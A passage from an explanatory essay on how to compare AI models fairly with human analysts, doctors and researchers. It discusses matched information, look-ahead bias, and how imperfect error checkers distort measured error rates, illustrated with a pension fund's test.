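If the model beat both the analyst with the best record and the vote of three analysts, people who trust only known experts would have little left to object to on this task. Forecasting could provide an even clearer test, because superforecasters already have scored records. If AI systems beat teams of superforecasters on several hundred new questions, and the teams had their normal time and tools, critics could no longer cite superforecasters as experts whom models had yet to match under fair conditions.

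People who object to ranking at all would find the most support in an order that kept changing. For example, the model might make fewer errors than people on some kinds of article and more on others, or fewer than every analyst but more than the analysts' vote. If the model made fewer errors than every group on nearly every kind of article, the choice of human baseline would no longer affect which did better.

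## Whether both sides had the same information

After choosing which analysts to test, the pension fund still has to give them and the model the same test. Suppose the analysts get blurry scans, a one-page memo and an afternoon, while the model gets clean text, detailed instructions and accounts that were already in its training data. If the model makes fewer errors, the fund can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model reading accounts better.

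Equal information has five parts:

- Source material: the documents and data that each side can see.
- Instructions and practice: what each side learns about how to do the task, including any examples or trial runs.
- Tools and references: search engines, textbooks, software and colleagues.
- Time: how long each side has, and the date by which it must answer.
- Knowledge of the outcome: whether either side could already have learned the answer.

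Studies often keep some of these equal and not others, and the differences don't always favour the model.

### Predicting earnings from anonymous accounts

In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (draft dated November 2024), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev asked GPT-4 Turbo to predict whether companies' earnings would rise or fall the following year. They gave it each company's balance sheet and income statement in a standard format, removed the company's name, and replaced the years with labels such as *t* and *t* − 1. They compared its predictions with analysts' forecasts for 39,533 company-years between 1983 and 2021.

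| Source of the prediction | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Assuming that last year's change continues | 49.11% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33% |
| Analysts, within a month of the accounts | 52.71% |
| Analysts, one to three months after | 55.95% |
| Analysts, four to six months after | 56.58% |
| Most accurate fifth of analysts in the previous year, within a month | 56.75% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.35% |

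The analysts had much more source material. They could read the managers' commentary and follow the industry and the news. Those who forecast later in the year also had one or two more quarterly reports. This difference can't explain GPT-4's lead, because it favoured the analysts. The comparison with the most accurate fifth of analysts also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 did better only because the group included weak ones.

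However, the model predicted whether earnings would rise or fall, while analysts forecast an amount of earnings per share. Kim and colleagues worked out the analysts' predicted direction from their median forecast. Suppose a company earned $2.00 per share last year, analysts forecast $2.03, and it then earns $1.99. The analysts were off by only four cents but count as wrong about the direction, while someone who forecast $1.00 would count as right. The result is therefore good evidence about predicting the direction of earnings, but weaker evidence about the forecasts that analysts sell.

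The analysts' extra material had some value. Their forecasts helped predict earnings even after Kim and colleagues accounted for GPT-4's predictions, and analysts did relatively better on companies with volatile earnings or losses.

Researchers can measure the effect of source material more directly by giving the same model different material. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, did this with 13 models and 45,964 quarterly reports from American companies. The models scored each company on how its shares would perform relative to the market, and the researchers correlated the ranking of these scores with the ranking of actual returns.

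Adding a company's rank against others on revenue, debt and similar measures to the managers' commentary raised the models' average correlation by 0.0089. Adding analysts' expectations instead produced no comparable gain, and the correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.071 to 0.061. So even when models and analysts get the same file, they may not both benefit from everything in it.

### Instructions and practice

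GPT-4 scored slightly below the analysts with a simple prompt and almost eight percentage points above them with a longer one. The longer prompt told it to identify trends, calculate financial ratios and interpret them before making a prediction. The model and the accounts were the same under both prompts, so the change in ranking came from the instructions alone.

The longer prompt was not necessarily an unfair advantage. Analysts learn these steps in their training and don't need a reminder, so including them arguably made the instructions more equal. It would have been unfair to try many prompts on the test questions and report only the best. If 20 prompts are all really 53% accurate and their errors are independent, the best will score about 57% by luck on a test of 500 companies. With 39,533 company-years, the best of 20 would gain only about half a percentage point, so this kind of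 luck can't explain the lead in Kim and colleagues' study.

Practice can also give people an advantage. In the 2016 contest, the statisticians could try out their methods beforehand, but the model could not. A fair test would give both sides the same worked examples and the same chance to practise before being scored.

### Whether the model already knew the answers

GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to April 2023, by which time companies had published nearly all of the earnings that Kim and colleagues asked it to predict. The data might therefore have included a company's 1991 earnings, which an analyst forecasting them in 1990 could not have known. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that this makes reasoning hard to distinguish from recall, particularly for widely reported figures such as share returns.

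A fairly small amount of recall could have produced GPT-4's lead. Suppose the model remembered the outcome in a share *r* of cases and was as accurate as the analysts in the rest. Then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.5271 = 0.6035,

which gives an *r* of about 0.16. Remembering about one answer in six would have been enough.

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could be recognising the companies or drawing on knowledge of later events. They showed it the anonymous accounts of 10,000 company-years and asked for the ten most likely company names. It named the right company in only about seven cases (0.07%) and usually offered the same famous names, such as Tesla and Amazon. It guessed the year correctly 2.95% of the time, and nearly always answered 2019, 2020 or 2021. A smaller test with the step-by-step prompt gave similar results. The model's forecasts were also less accurate around the 2008 financial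 crisis and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when knowledge of later events should have helped most.

The best test used earnings that companies published after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 predicted the direction of 2023 earnings with 58.96% accuracy. If it had beaten the analysts only by remembering results from its training data, its accuracy should have been closer to their usual 53%. The test covers only one year, though, and GPT-4's accuracy varied by year, from 59.01% for 2019 to 54.36% for 2021.

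The model could still have benefited from later knowledge without recognising any company, because it had been trained on decades of financial research that an analyst in 1985 could not have seen. But Kim and colleagues trained a small neural network for each year, using only data from the previous five years, and these networks were 60.45% accurate on a larger sample on which GPT-4 was 60.31% accurate. An accuracy of about 60% was therefore possible without later knowledge.

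*Caution Ahead*, a paper on AI in accounting and finance, is more sceptical about such research. It finds that language models reason poorly with numbers and that commercial models have significant look-ahead bias, meaning access to information that nobody had at the time of the decision. It concludes that much of the models' apparent superiority comes from such problems. The finding about numbers is probably out of date, but look-ahead bias can affect any model tested on events from before its training ended. In Kim and colleagues' study, the anonymous accounts and the 2023 result make it unlikely that recall explains the model's whole lead.

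Other models have had mixed results. On a fifth of Kim and colleagues' full sample, Google's Gemini 1.5 was 59.15% accurate, close to GPT-4's 61.05%, but GPT-3.5 was only 52.29% accurate. The 13 models in Wang and colleagues' study did not consistently beat individual analysts at forecasting earnings per share. Those models had to predict the amount of the next quarter's earnings rather than whether the next year's would rise or fall, so the study isn't a direct replication of Kim and colleagues' work. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

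Using only events from after a model's training is a good but incomplete safeguard. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compares a model's scores for research papers with whether journals later published them. Every publication decision came after the model's training data ended, but an author's website might already have listed a paper as forthcoming. The researchers therefore asked the model what had happened to each paper in a separate session, first giving it only the title and then adding the authors' names.

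An early signal makes the comparison unfair only if one side couldn't use it. If a company announces in March that it will borrow heavily, it is fair for a model to use the announcement to forecast higher debt in December, as long as the fund's analysts could have read it too.

### Forecasts made before the results

A test can rule out recall of the outcome by collecting every forecast before the outcome is public. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes such a test. Samaya, a start-up that sells financial AI, supplied forecasts for 50 large companies at least a day before each announced its results in October and November 2026. Each forecast was for either revenue or earnings per share, whichever mattered more for that company. Samaya's forecast was closer to the actual result than the analysts' average forecast,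 as supplied by Bloomberg, for 40 of the 50 companies.

| Company and measure | Analysts' consensus | Samaya | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.77 billion | $34.52 billion | $34.31 billion |
| UPS, adjusted earnings per share | $1.62 | $1.65 | $1.67 |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.18 billion | $2.30 billion | $2.31 billion |
| Permian Resources, earnings per share | $0.625 | $0.69 | $0.69 |
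| Yum Brands, earnings per share | $1.49 | $1.42 | $1.56 |

If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a score of at least 40 would happen by chance about once in 84,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme, because the companies reported in the same quarter and the same economic surprises could have affected many of them. Samaya also helped to choose the companies, and it approached *Fortune* itself, which a start-up with a poor forecasting system would have been less likely to do.

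A forecast can beat the consensus without being very accurate. A forecast of $1.63 for UPS would have beaten the consensus of $1.62 while still being four cents too low. Someone who adjusts the consensus slightly can win whenever they guess correctly whether the result will be higher or lower. If companies usually do better than analysts expect, adding one cent to the consensus every time would win most of the time. But Roberts reports that most of Samaya's wins were by a considerable margin, so small adjustments are unlikely to explain them.

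The two sides may also have had different news. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that analysts don't always revise their forecasts when news arrives, so a consensus can include outdated forecasts. Suppose four analysts forecast earnings of $1.60 per share a month before the announcement. News of strong sales then leads a fifth to forecast $1.70, which makes the consensus $1.62. If the company earns $1.70, an AI system that read the same news and forecast $1.68 would beat the consensus but lose to the one analyst who had used the news. A fairer test would use only forecasts that analysts had made or confirmed on the day Samaya submitted its own.

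The analysts had an advantage in source material. Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, said that the system relied on public information such as filings, news and interviews. The analysts' consensus tended to beat the system on very large companies, about which there is a lot of private research that the system mostly lacked. Samaya will probably add analysts' notes, although Raghu is concerned that they could bias the system.

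Wang and colleagues found some support for this concern when they asked models to adjust the analysts' consensus instead of forecasting from scratch. The share of the models' forecasts that fell within the analysts' range rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the forecasts became less accurate.

Samaya's result is strong evidence that its system beat the consensus investors use, at least for one quarter. It doesn't show that the system beat the best analysts, because the consensus is an average, and an analyst who was especially well informed about one company might have beaten both the consensus and the system.

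### Doctors without their references

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with a diagnostic system built by Microsoft. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. In each, the doctor or AI system received a short description of the patient, then could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it.

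Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has a single language model play five doctors with different jobs. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little information.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, lower-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
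| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but they could not use search engines, language models or other outside sources. Nori and colleagues set this rule because the doctors might otherwise find the published cases online or see the diagnosis suggested in a search engine's AI summary. The researchers acknowledge that working doctors can consult guidelines, textbooks and colleagues.

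The language models could not look anything up during the test either, but this did not make the conditions equal. A doctor who can't remember the signs of a rare disease would normally check a reference, which the ban prevented. A model has been trained on a great deal of medical writing and can still use what it learned without an internet connection.

Nobody knows how much references would have helped. The most accurate doctor got 41% right, so references would have had to help enormously for the average doctor to reach 80%. A smaller improvement seems likely, especially for rare diseases that a doctor would recognise on reading about them. There does not appear to be a later version of the test in which doctors could use their usual references.

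The doctors may also have worked too quickly. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In a hospital, a doctor would often have days to think about a case this difficult and see how the patient responded.

Microsoft's developers could refine their system on 248 of the cases, whereas the doctors never learned whether their diagnoses were right. That difference explains little of the gap, because o3 was already 78.6% accurate with a minimal prompt. The doctors ordering fewer tests doesn't explain it either, since the lower-cost version of MAI-DxO spent less than they did. Prior exposure to the cases in training is also an unlikely cause. The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases. The journal published most of these after the models' training data ended, and the AI systems tended to do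 better on them than on the full set.

All 21 doctors were generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. A generalist with access to references is a reasonable baseline for a patient who can see only a general practitioner, but would be much too weak a baseline for a hospital with its own specialists. The cases included no healthy patients, so the test could not measure how often either side would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one.

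### Getting the information from a patient

In Microsoft's test, the simulated patient answered every clear question accurately and in clinical language. Real patients may leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to rely on an ordinary person's description in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

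Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek medical help. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. The participants named the conditions they thought were relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

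When the models received the full written scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People using the models also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

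In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. The larger drop came afterwards, when participants left correct suggestions out of their answers. Choosing the right suggestion was hard because the models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct.

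Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information that the model needed, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

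The study did not have doctors interview the same people, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would have obtained better information. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone really ill might describe the symptoms more fully or, if frightened, less clearly.

All three models are now old, and Reiter argues in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* that their individual scores therefore matter little. Reiter is much more interested in the difference in performance between giving a model the scenario and having a user explain it, because all three models showed it. General practitioners have told Reiter that getting accurate information from patients is often the hardest part of diagnosis. A newer model might ask better questions, but a higher score on written cases would not be evidence that it does. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with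 simulated patients, the models did better than they had with real people.

At the pension fund, a model that reads annual reports would receive all the available text, but a model that advises members about retirement would depend on what they think to mention. Testing the advisory model on complete written cases would probably understate its error rate.

### What a fair test would require

For the debt figures, the fund could meet most of these requirements without much difficulty:

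1. Use annual reports that companies published after the model's training data ended, and collect all answers before anyone on either side can see the reference answers.
2. Give the analysts and the model the same files, and set the same date for the latest news they may use.
3. Give both the same written rules and worked examples, and settle the model's prompt before the test begins.
4. Let both use the references and software they would have at work.
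5. Allow the analysts as much time as the job normally gives them, and record the time and cost for both sides.

If the task depends on information from customers or patients, both the model and the analysts should have to get it from real people.

Giving both sides exactly the same conditions would sometimes make the test less realistic. A model can read 200 reports in the time an analyst takes to read one, while an analyst can call a company's finance department about a puzzling footnote. If the test banned such calls and limited the model to one report an hour, the conditions would be more equal, but the fund would learn little about how many errors to expect from either at work.

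The fund should therefore remove differences that exist only because of the test and keep those that will continue in the job. Doctors will have references when they treat patients, so a test meant to guide a hospital should allow references. Analysts may still have private research that a model can't see, and any advantage it gives them is real. The test should exclude knowledge of the outcome, because neither an analyst nor a model will know next year's earnings when the fund needs a forecast.

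## Who decides what counts as an error

Even when a test is fair, someone has to mark the answers. The pension fund can check debt figures against audited balance sheets, but it has nothing similar for reports on whether its retirement-planning course works. A reader has to decide what is wrong with each report, so the measured error rate will depend on how strict and how accurate that reader is.

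Language models increasingly check research for errors, because checking it by hand is slow and expensive. A model can miss real errors and flag ones that don't exist, and it may do so more often with human analysts' work than with models' work, or the reverse.

The definition of an error can change the error rate tenfold. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) sorts the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 mathematics preprints from before August 2026. In 28% of the papers, the author's intention was clear but the literal statement had a gap. Another 30% contained an error that was simple to repair, and in 6% a central claim needed reworking. The share of papers with an error is therefore 64%, 36% or 6%, depending on which of these count as errors. In the finance project, Huang and colleagues instead counted any systematic departure from human practice as an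 AI error.

### Assigning blame for a discrepancy

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeat the analyses in 48 economics and political science papers. The agents received the original data and a description of the method, but not the paper or the authors' code. Another model had extracted the description from the paper, leaving out the results. The agents wrote new code for each table, and a program compared their numbers with the published ones. The Institute for Replication had already classified all 48 papers as fully reproducible from the authors' materials.

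The best of seven combinations of model and agent software, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, got the direction right in 91% of the estimates it produced. Always guessing a positive effect would have scored 68%. Where the numbers differed too much, GPT-5.4 compared the agent's code with the authors' code and described the difference. An AI auditor then looked for where the documents began to differ.

| Where the problem arose | Who got the blame |
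|---|---|
| The authors' files lacked some of the data | Authors |
| The paper omitted or contradicted something in the authors' code | Authors |
| The extracted description omitted or misstated something in the paper | AI |
| The agent did not follow the extracted description | AI |

The largest share of the discrepancies fell in the second row. Kohler and colleagues call these "original errors", though they don't mean that the papers' findings were wrong. For example, one paper did not mention that its data used the code 200 for Democrats. One agent guessed 100 and another 200. The first agent's wrong numbers counted as the original authors' error, although a careful human analyst might have asked what the codes meant before using them.

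*The Economist*, quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, described the blame for discrepancies as roughly equal between AI and people, and as shifting towards people when the model was better. A better model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so vague papers account for a larger share of the remaining discrepancies. The shift is therefore not evidence that good models make fewer errors than researchers.

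Suppose a weak agent produces 100 discrepancies, 60 from its own mistakes and 40 because the papers were vague. A stronger agent makes only 10 mistakes and guesses some of the missing details correctly, so vague papers cause only 30 discrepancies. The share attributed to the authors rises from 40% to 75%, but the number falls by a quarter. Kohler and colleagues likewise report that better agents generally had fewer discrepancies attributed to the authors, because they resolved more of the ambiguities. The study has no human baseline for this task, because nobody asked human analysts to redo the 48 papers from the same descriptions.

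The blame labels are also uncertain. When researchers on the project reviewed 53 of the discrepancies, they confirmed 49 as real. They agreed with the AI about who was at fault in 33 of those 49 cases, disagreed in 6 and were unsure about 10. A second researcher independently reviewed 27 of the cases and reached the same verdict on fault in only 13, mainly because one of the two was unsure more often.

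Kohler and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 assign the blame for 334 discrepancies that GPT-5.4 had already judged. The share blamed on the agents rose from 32.6% to 44.6%. The rise was similar for GPT models (12.8 points) and for the others (10.7 points), which suggests that GPT-5.4 had not favoured other GPT models, though the sample was too small to rule it out. The two strongest agents had the lowest shares of blame with both judges, so that pattern seems more reliable than the percentages.

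The program that compared the numbers made mistakes too. Kohler and colleagues informally checked the largest differences and found that most came from mismatched units, such as a paper reporting dollars when its data were in cents. An analyst would recognise the two figures as the same amount.

### How many errors AI checkers find

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, so they needed an automated checker. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they wrote a codebook of the errors that a study of a government policy can contain, then measured each AI checker's recall, the share of known errors it detected.

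Recall was about 30% in early 2025, when the first reasoning models were available. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a benchmark from May 2025, the best model, o3, found only 21.1% of the errors in a set of research papers, and only 6.1% of its flags were correct. Results from 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what a current checker would miss.

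The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one, a serious limitation for checking papers that may contain many. The checkers' stated confidence was also too poorly calibrated to show when a person should take over. The 99% covers only errors in the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott consider incomplete and expect to revise.

A checker can achieve high recall by flagging everything, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision, the share of a checker's findings that are real, by having an expert judge the findings. They used Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it, rather than Codex 5.6 Sol. The 99% and the precision figures therefore describe different models and can't be combined to describe one checker.

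### Correcting for an imperfect checker

If we know how often a checker is wrong, we can estimate the true share of papers with a serious error from the share it flags. This requires two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of papers with a serious error that the checker flags (recall, counted by paper). Specificity is the share of sound papers that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged papers are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

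flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 40% of papers. The true share of papers with a serious error is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, less than half the share flagged. Out of 1,000 papers, about 167 have a serious error, and the checker flags 150 of them. It also flags 250 of the 833 sound papers, so most of the papers it flags are sound.

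The answer depends heavily on specificity, as the table shows for the same flagged rate and sensitivity.

| Specificity | True rate when the checker flags 40% |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0% |

Specificity is hard to measure because it requires papers known to be sound. Precision is easier, since an expert only has to examine the flags, but it changes with the share of papers that have errors. In the example, 150 of the 400 flagged papers have a real error, a precision of 37.5%. If the same checker read a collection in which half the papers had a serious error, its precision would be 75%. A developer's precision figure may therefore be a poor guide to how many flags on the fund's own reports would be correct.

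A checker can reverse the ranking of people and models. For example, it might flag 12% of the analysts' reports and 8% of the model's, with a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. If it is less familiar with the analysts' way of writing, its specificity might be 0.92 for their reports and 0.98 for the model's. The corrected error rates are then 4.9% for the analysts and 6.8% for the model. A fund that compared only the flags would have wrongly chosen the model, so it needs to measure the checker's mistakes separately for the analysts and the model.

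### AI-written papers and papers in top journals

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI checker on their 1,000 AI-written papers. According to the *Economist* article that Cowen quotes, the checker found errors in every paper and severe errors in 842 of them, including some that invalidated a paper's main result.

*The Economist* then worked with Refine, a company that checks research, on a rough human comparison. Refine randomly chose 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them, and a person looked over the results for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one serious error.

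*The Economist* warns that the two exercises behind the 84% and 10% figures are not directly comparable, although the gap seems to favour human economists overwhelmingly. The 1,000 AI papers were the project's whole output, whereas the journal papers had passed referees and editors, who reject weak work and ask for corrections. A fairer comparison would use economists' first drafts, or only the AI papers that a good journal would accept.

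The human papers may also have had help from AI. Proofs and Prompts reports that many mathematicians now run drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. In its search for counterexamples, the share of papers with a major error fell from 5.95% before August 2026 to 1.46% in August and September. The later figure is only 2 of 137 papers, so the fall could be partly chance. If economists do the same, Refine was measuring the errors of people who had already used an AI checker.

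The two exercises also used different procedures to check for errors, and a "severe" error in one might not count as a "grave" error in the other. Refine's human reviewer could discard false alarms before they were counted, while the 842 came from an automated scan.

False alarms might explain the whole gap. If only 10% of the AI papers really had a severe error, even a checker with a sensitivity of 0.99 would have to wrongly flag about 83% of the sound papers to reach 842. A rate that high is possible because false alarms accumulate within a paper. Refine's models raised about 42 issues per paper. If a checker raised 42 minor issues in each sound paper and independently misjudged each issue as severe 4% of the time, it would flag 82% of sound papers.

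This calculation shows why the expert's judgments of precision matter more here than the 99% recall, but it doesn't show that the 842 are mostly false alarms. The AI papers probably contain more serious errors than accepted journal papers, because referees should have removed many of the journal papers' errors. But we can't tell from these figures whether the AI papers contain more than economists' unreviewed drafts, or how large the difference is.

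Refine's figure is uncertain too. If the models and the reviewer found a grave error in exactly 10 of the 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. The figure would be too low if they missed errors. If they found only half of the papers with grave errors and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 20%.

### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

In a much larger study of leading economics journals, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model and the original data and code to rerun the calculations in 4,452 articles. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

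A discrepancy is much easier to find than a grave error. A figure copied wrongly into an appendix would count as a discrepancy even if it didn't affect the article's conclusion. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' study averaged 296 numbers in their tables. If each number in an article of that size had an independent one in 200 chance of not matching, 77% of articles would contain at least one mismatch. Panko's spreadsheets followed the same pattern.

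Schwartz and colleagues also tested how easily results changed when they removed a little data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, leaving out a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. The calculations in these articles may all be correct. A strict checker might still count relying on a fragile result as an error, while another would not.

The work is unfinished, and its checks of appendices are less complete than its checks of articles, so the 78% may change. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, but the company has not endorsed the results. The figure is good evidence that published numbers often don't match a model's attempt to recompute them. It is not the share of economics articles that are wrong, and it can't be compared with the result for the 842 AI papers.

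### When the checker makes the error

In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but Durrett (2026) points out in *In defense of astrophysics* that most of them got only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that the model had checked in depth.

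Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the claimed errors in papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical composition of galaxies relates to their mass. The audit listed as an error the paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and therefore not an error. The audit's proposed correction relied too heavily on one calibration method that specialists generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the 2015 paper, since the audit listed one of his own papers among those that criticised it.

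Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors were the AI's own and that experts could spot them quickly. His evidence shows that the headline number is unreliable, but it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because Torrey looked at only a few claims and chose papers he already knew. A random sample of 50 claims, judged by specialists, would be much more informative.

The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez had the opposite experience, which he describes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026). He used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, which he had long suspected might contain a mistake. Five flags are too few to establish high precision, since a checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about 5% of the time.

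The subject matter may explain much of the contrast. A mathematician can confirm that a step in an argument fails, but judging a claim such as "simulations match observations" requires deciding how close the match has to be. *To Err Is Human* (2025) avoids some of these disputes by looking for objective mistakes in published AI research. Its checker, based on GPT-5, also proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified, which gives readers a specific correction to check.

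Another safeguard is to have several models check one another. Cowen (2026), in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, quotes an audit of 138 economics papers in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra worked separately and a third agent tried to refute each of their findings. The audit lists 147 problems serious enough to change a headline number, with at least one in 69% of the papers. AI agents made these judgments, and the economists might have good answers to them. All three agents could also make the same mistake, and the checks would then miss it.

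Human experts are also an imperfect reference. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a test in which specialists with PhD-level training verified claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. On claims whose answers the researchers already knew, the specialists, working without assistance, were right only 60.8% of the time. If their verdicts had been the reference answers, a model that judged all of these claims correctly would have been marked wrong on 39.2% of them.

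Models may already be better than people at some kinds of checking. Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, reports that they beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. However, *The Economist* describes an experiment on economic theory by Alexis Akira Toda in which AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not reliably replace the person who knew where to look. A specialist and a model may therefore check better together than either would alone, especially if the specialist reviews what the model flags without knowing whose work it is.

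### Using one checker for both sides

For a better comparison, organisers would collect economists' first drafts and AI-written drafts on the same questions, hide who wrote each one, and give them all to the same checker. Specialists would examine separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged drafts. At least two would judge each sampled draft and discuss any disagreement. The organisers would estimate the checker's sensitivity and specificity separately for the human and AI drafts, then publish the corrected error rates at several levels of severity.

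People who compare models with the staff who normally do the work should reject the AI system if its drafts had a higher corrected rate of serious errors than drafts by the economists it would replace. They would need more evidence than the 842 papers, because nobody has checked those economists' drafts in the same way.

Trusting only known experts would be harder to defend if specialists checked the reported errors and confirmed fewer serious ones in AI papers than in papers accepted by the top journals. It would be easier to defend if specialists rejected most of the error reports on the journal papers, as Torrey did with the first astrophysics claim, but upheld most of those on the AI papers.

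The case against ranking people and AI systems would be strongest if their order changed with the checker or with the definition of a serious error. If the order stayed the same under several checkers and at every level of severity, the choice of checker would no longer be a reason to refuse a ranking.

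## Whether models find and correct their own mistakes

The pension fund's manager trusts the analyst partly because she sometimes comes back an hour later to correct a figure. Critics who want models to meet the standard of known experts assume that good analysts do this and models don't. The assumption combines four abilities:

- **Knowing that one may be wrong.** The analyst marks an airline's debt as doubtful because its leases are complicated.
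- **Finding the error unprompted.** She rereads the accounts and sees that she left out a lease.
- **Repairing the error once told.** A colleague points out the missing lease, and she adds it correctly.
- **Not repeating the error.** She includes leases of that kind in next year's figures.

One ability doesn't guarantee the next. An analyst can rightly doubt a figure and still fail to find what is wrong with it.

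### Knowing when an answer may be wrong

People can be very bad at this, as Panko's overconfident students were. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models by giving online participants and chatbots the same guessing games and quizzes. In three of the five studies, both estimated how many answers they would get right, then did so again after finishing. They got feedback in a short practice round but never learned their score in the main one, so only the experience of doing the task could improve the second estimate.

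The table gives the average distance between the estimated and actual scores, before and after the task.

| | 20 sketches to identify | 22 trivia questions | 30 questions about a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95, then 2.36 | 3.51, then 3.72 | 4.84, then 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47, then 3.67 | 3.39, then 3.42 | 6.39, then 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10, then 13.47 | 4.94, then 6.65 | 1.57, then 3.58 |
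| Claude Sonnet | Not tested | 2.15, then 1.44 | 1.08, then 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | Not tested | 2.50, then 2.07 | 3.98, then 3.64 |

Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. People's estimates improved clearly on the sketches, marginally on the university questions and not at all on the trivia. Claude Haiku was the only model whose estimates improved both times it took part.

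ChatGPT and Gemini gained less from experience than people did, which supports the critics. But Claude Sonnet's estimates were much closer to its actual scores than people's were to theirs, both before and after each quiz. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the human baseline was random people. Cash and colleagues suggest that comparing the best models with domain experts might be fairer.

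People and models can estimate their total score well without knowing which answers to recheck. On the trivia questions, people's confidence in individual answers was no better than chance at predicting which were right (an AUROC of 0.50), while Claude Sonnet's was slightly useful (0.65). On the sketches, confidence was a much better guide for both people (0.79) and ChatGPT (0.76).

Some newer models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

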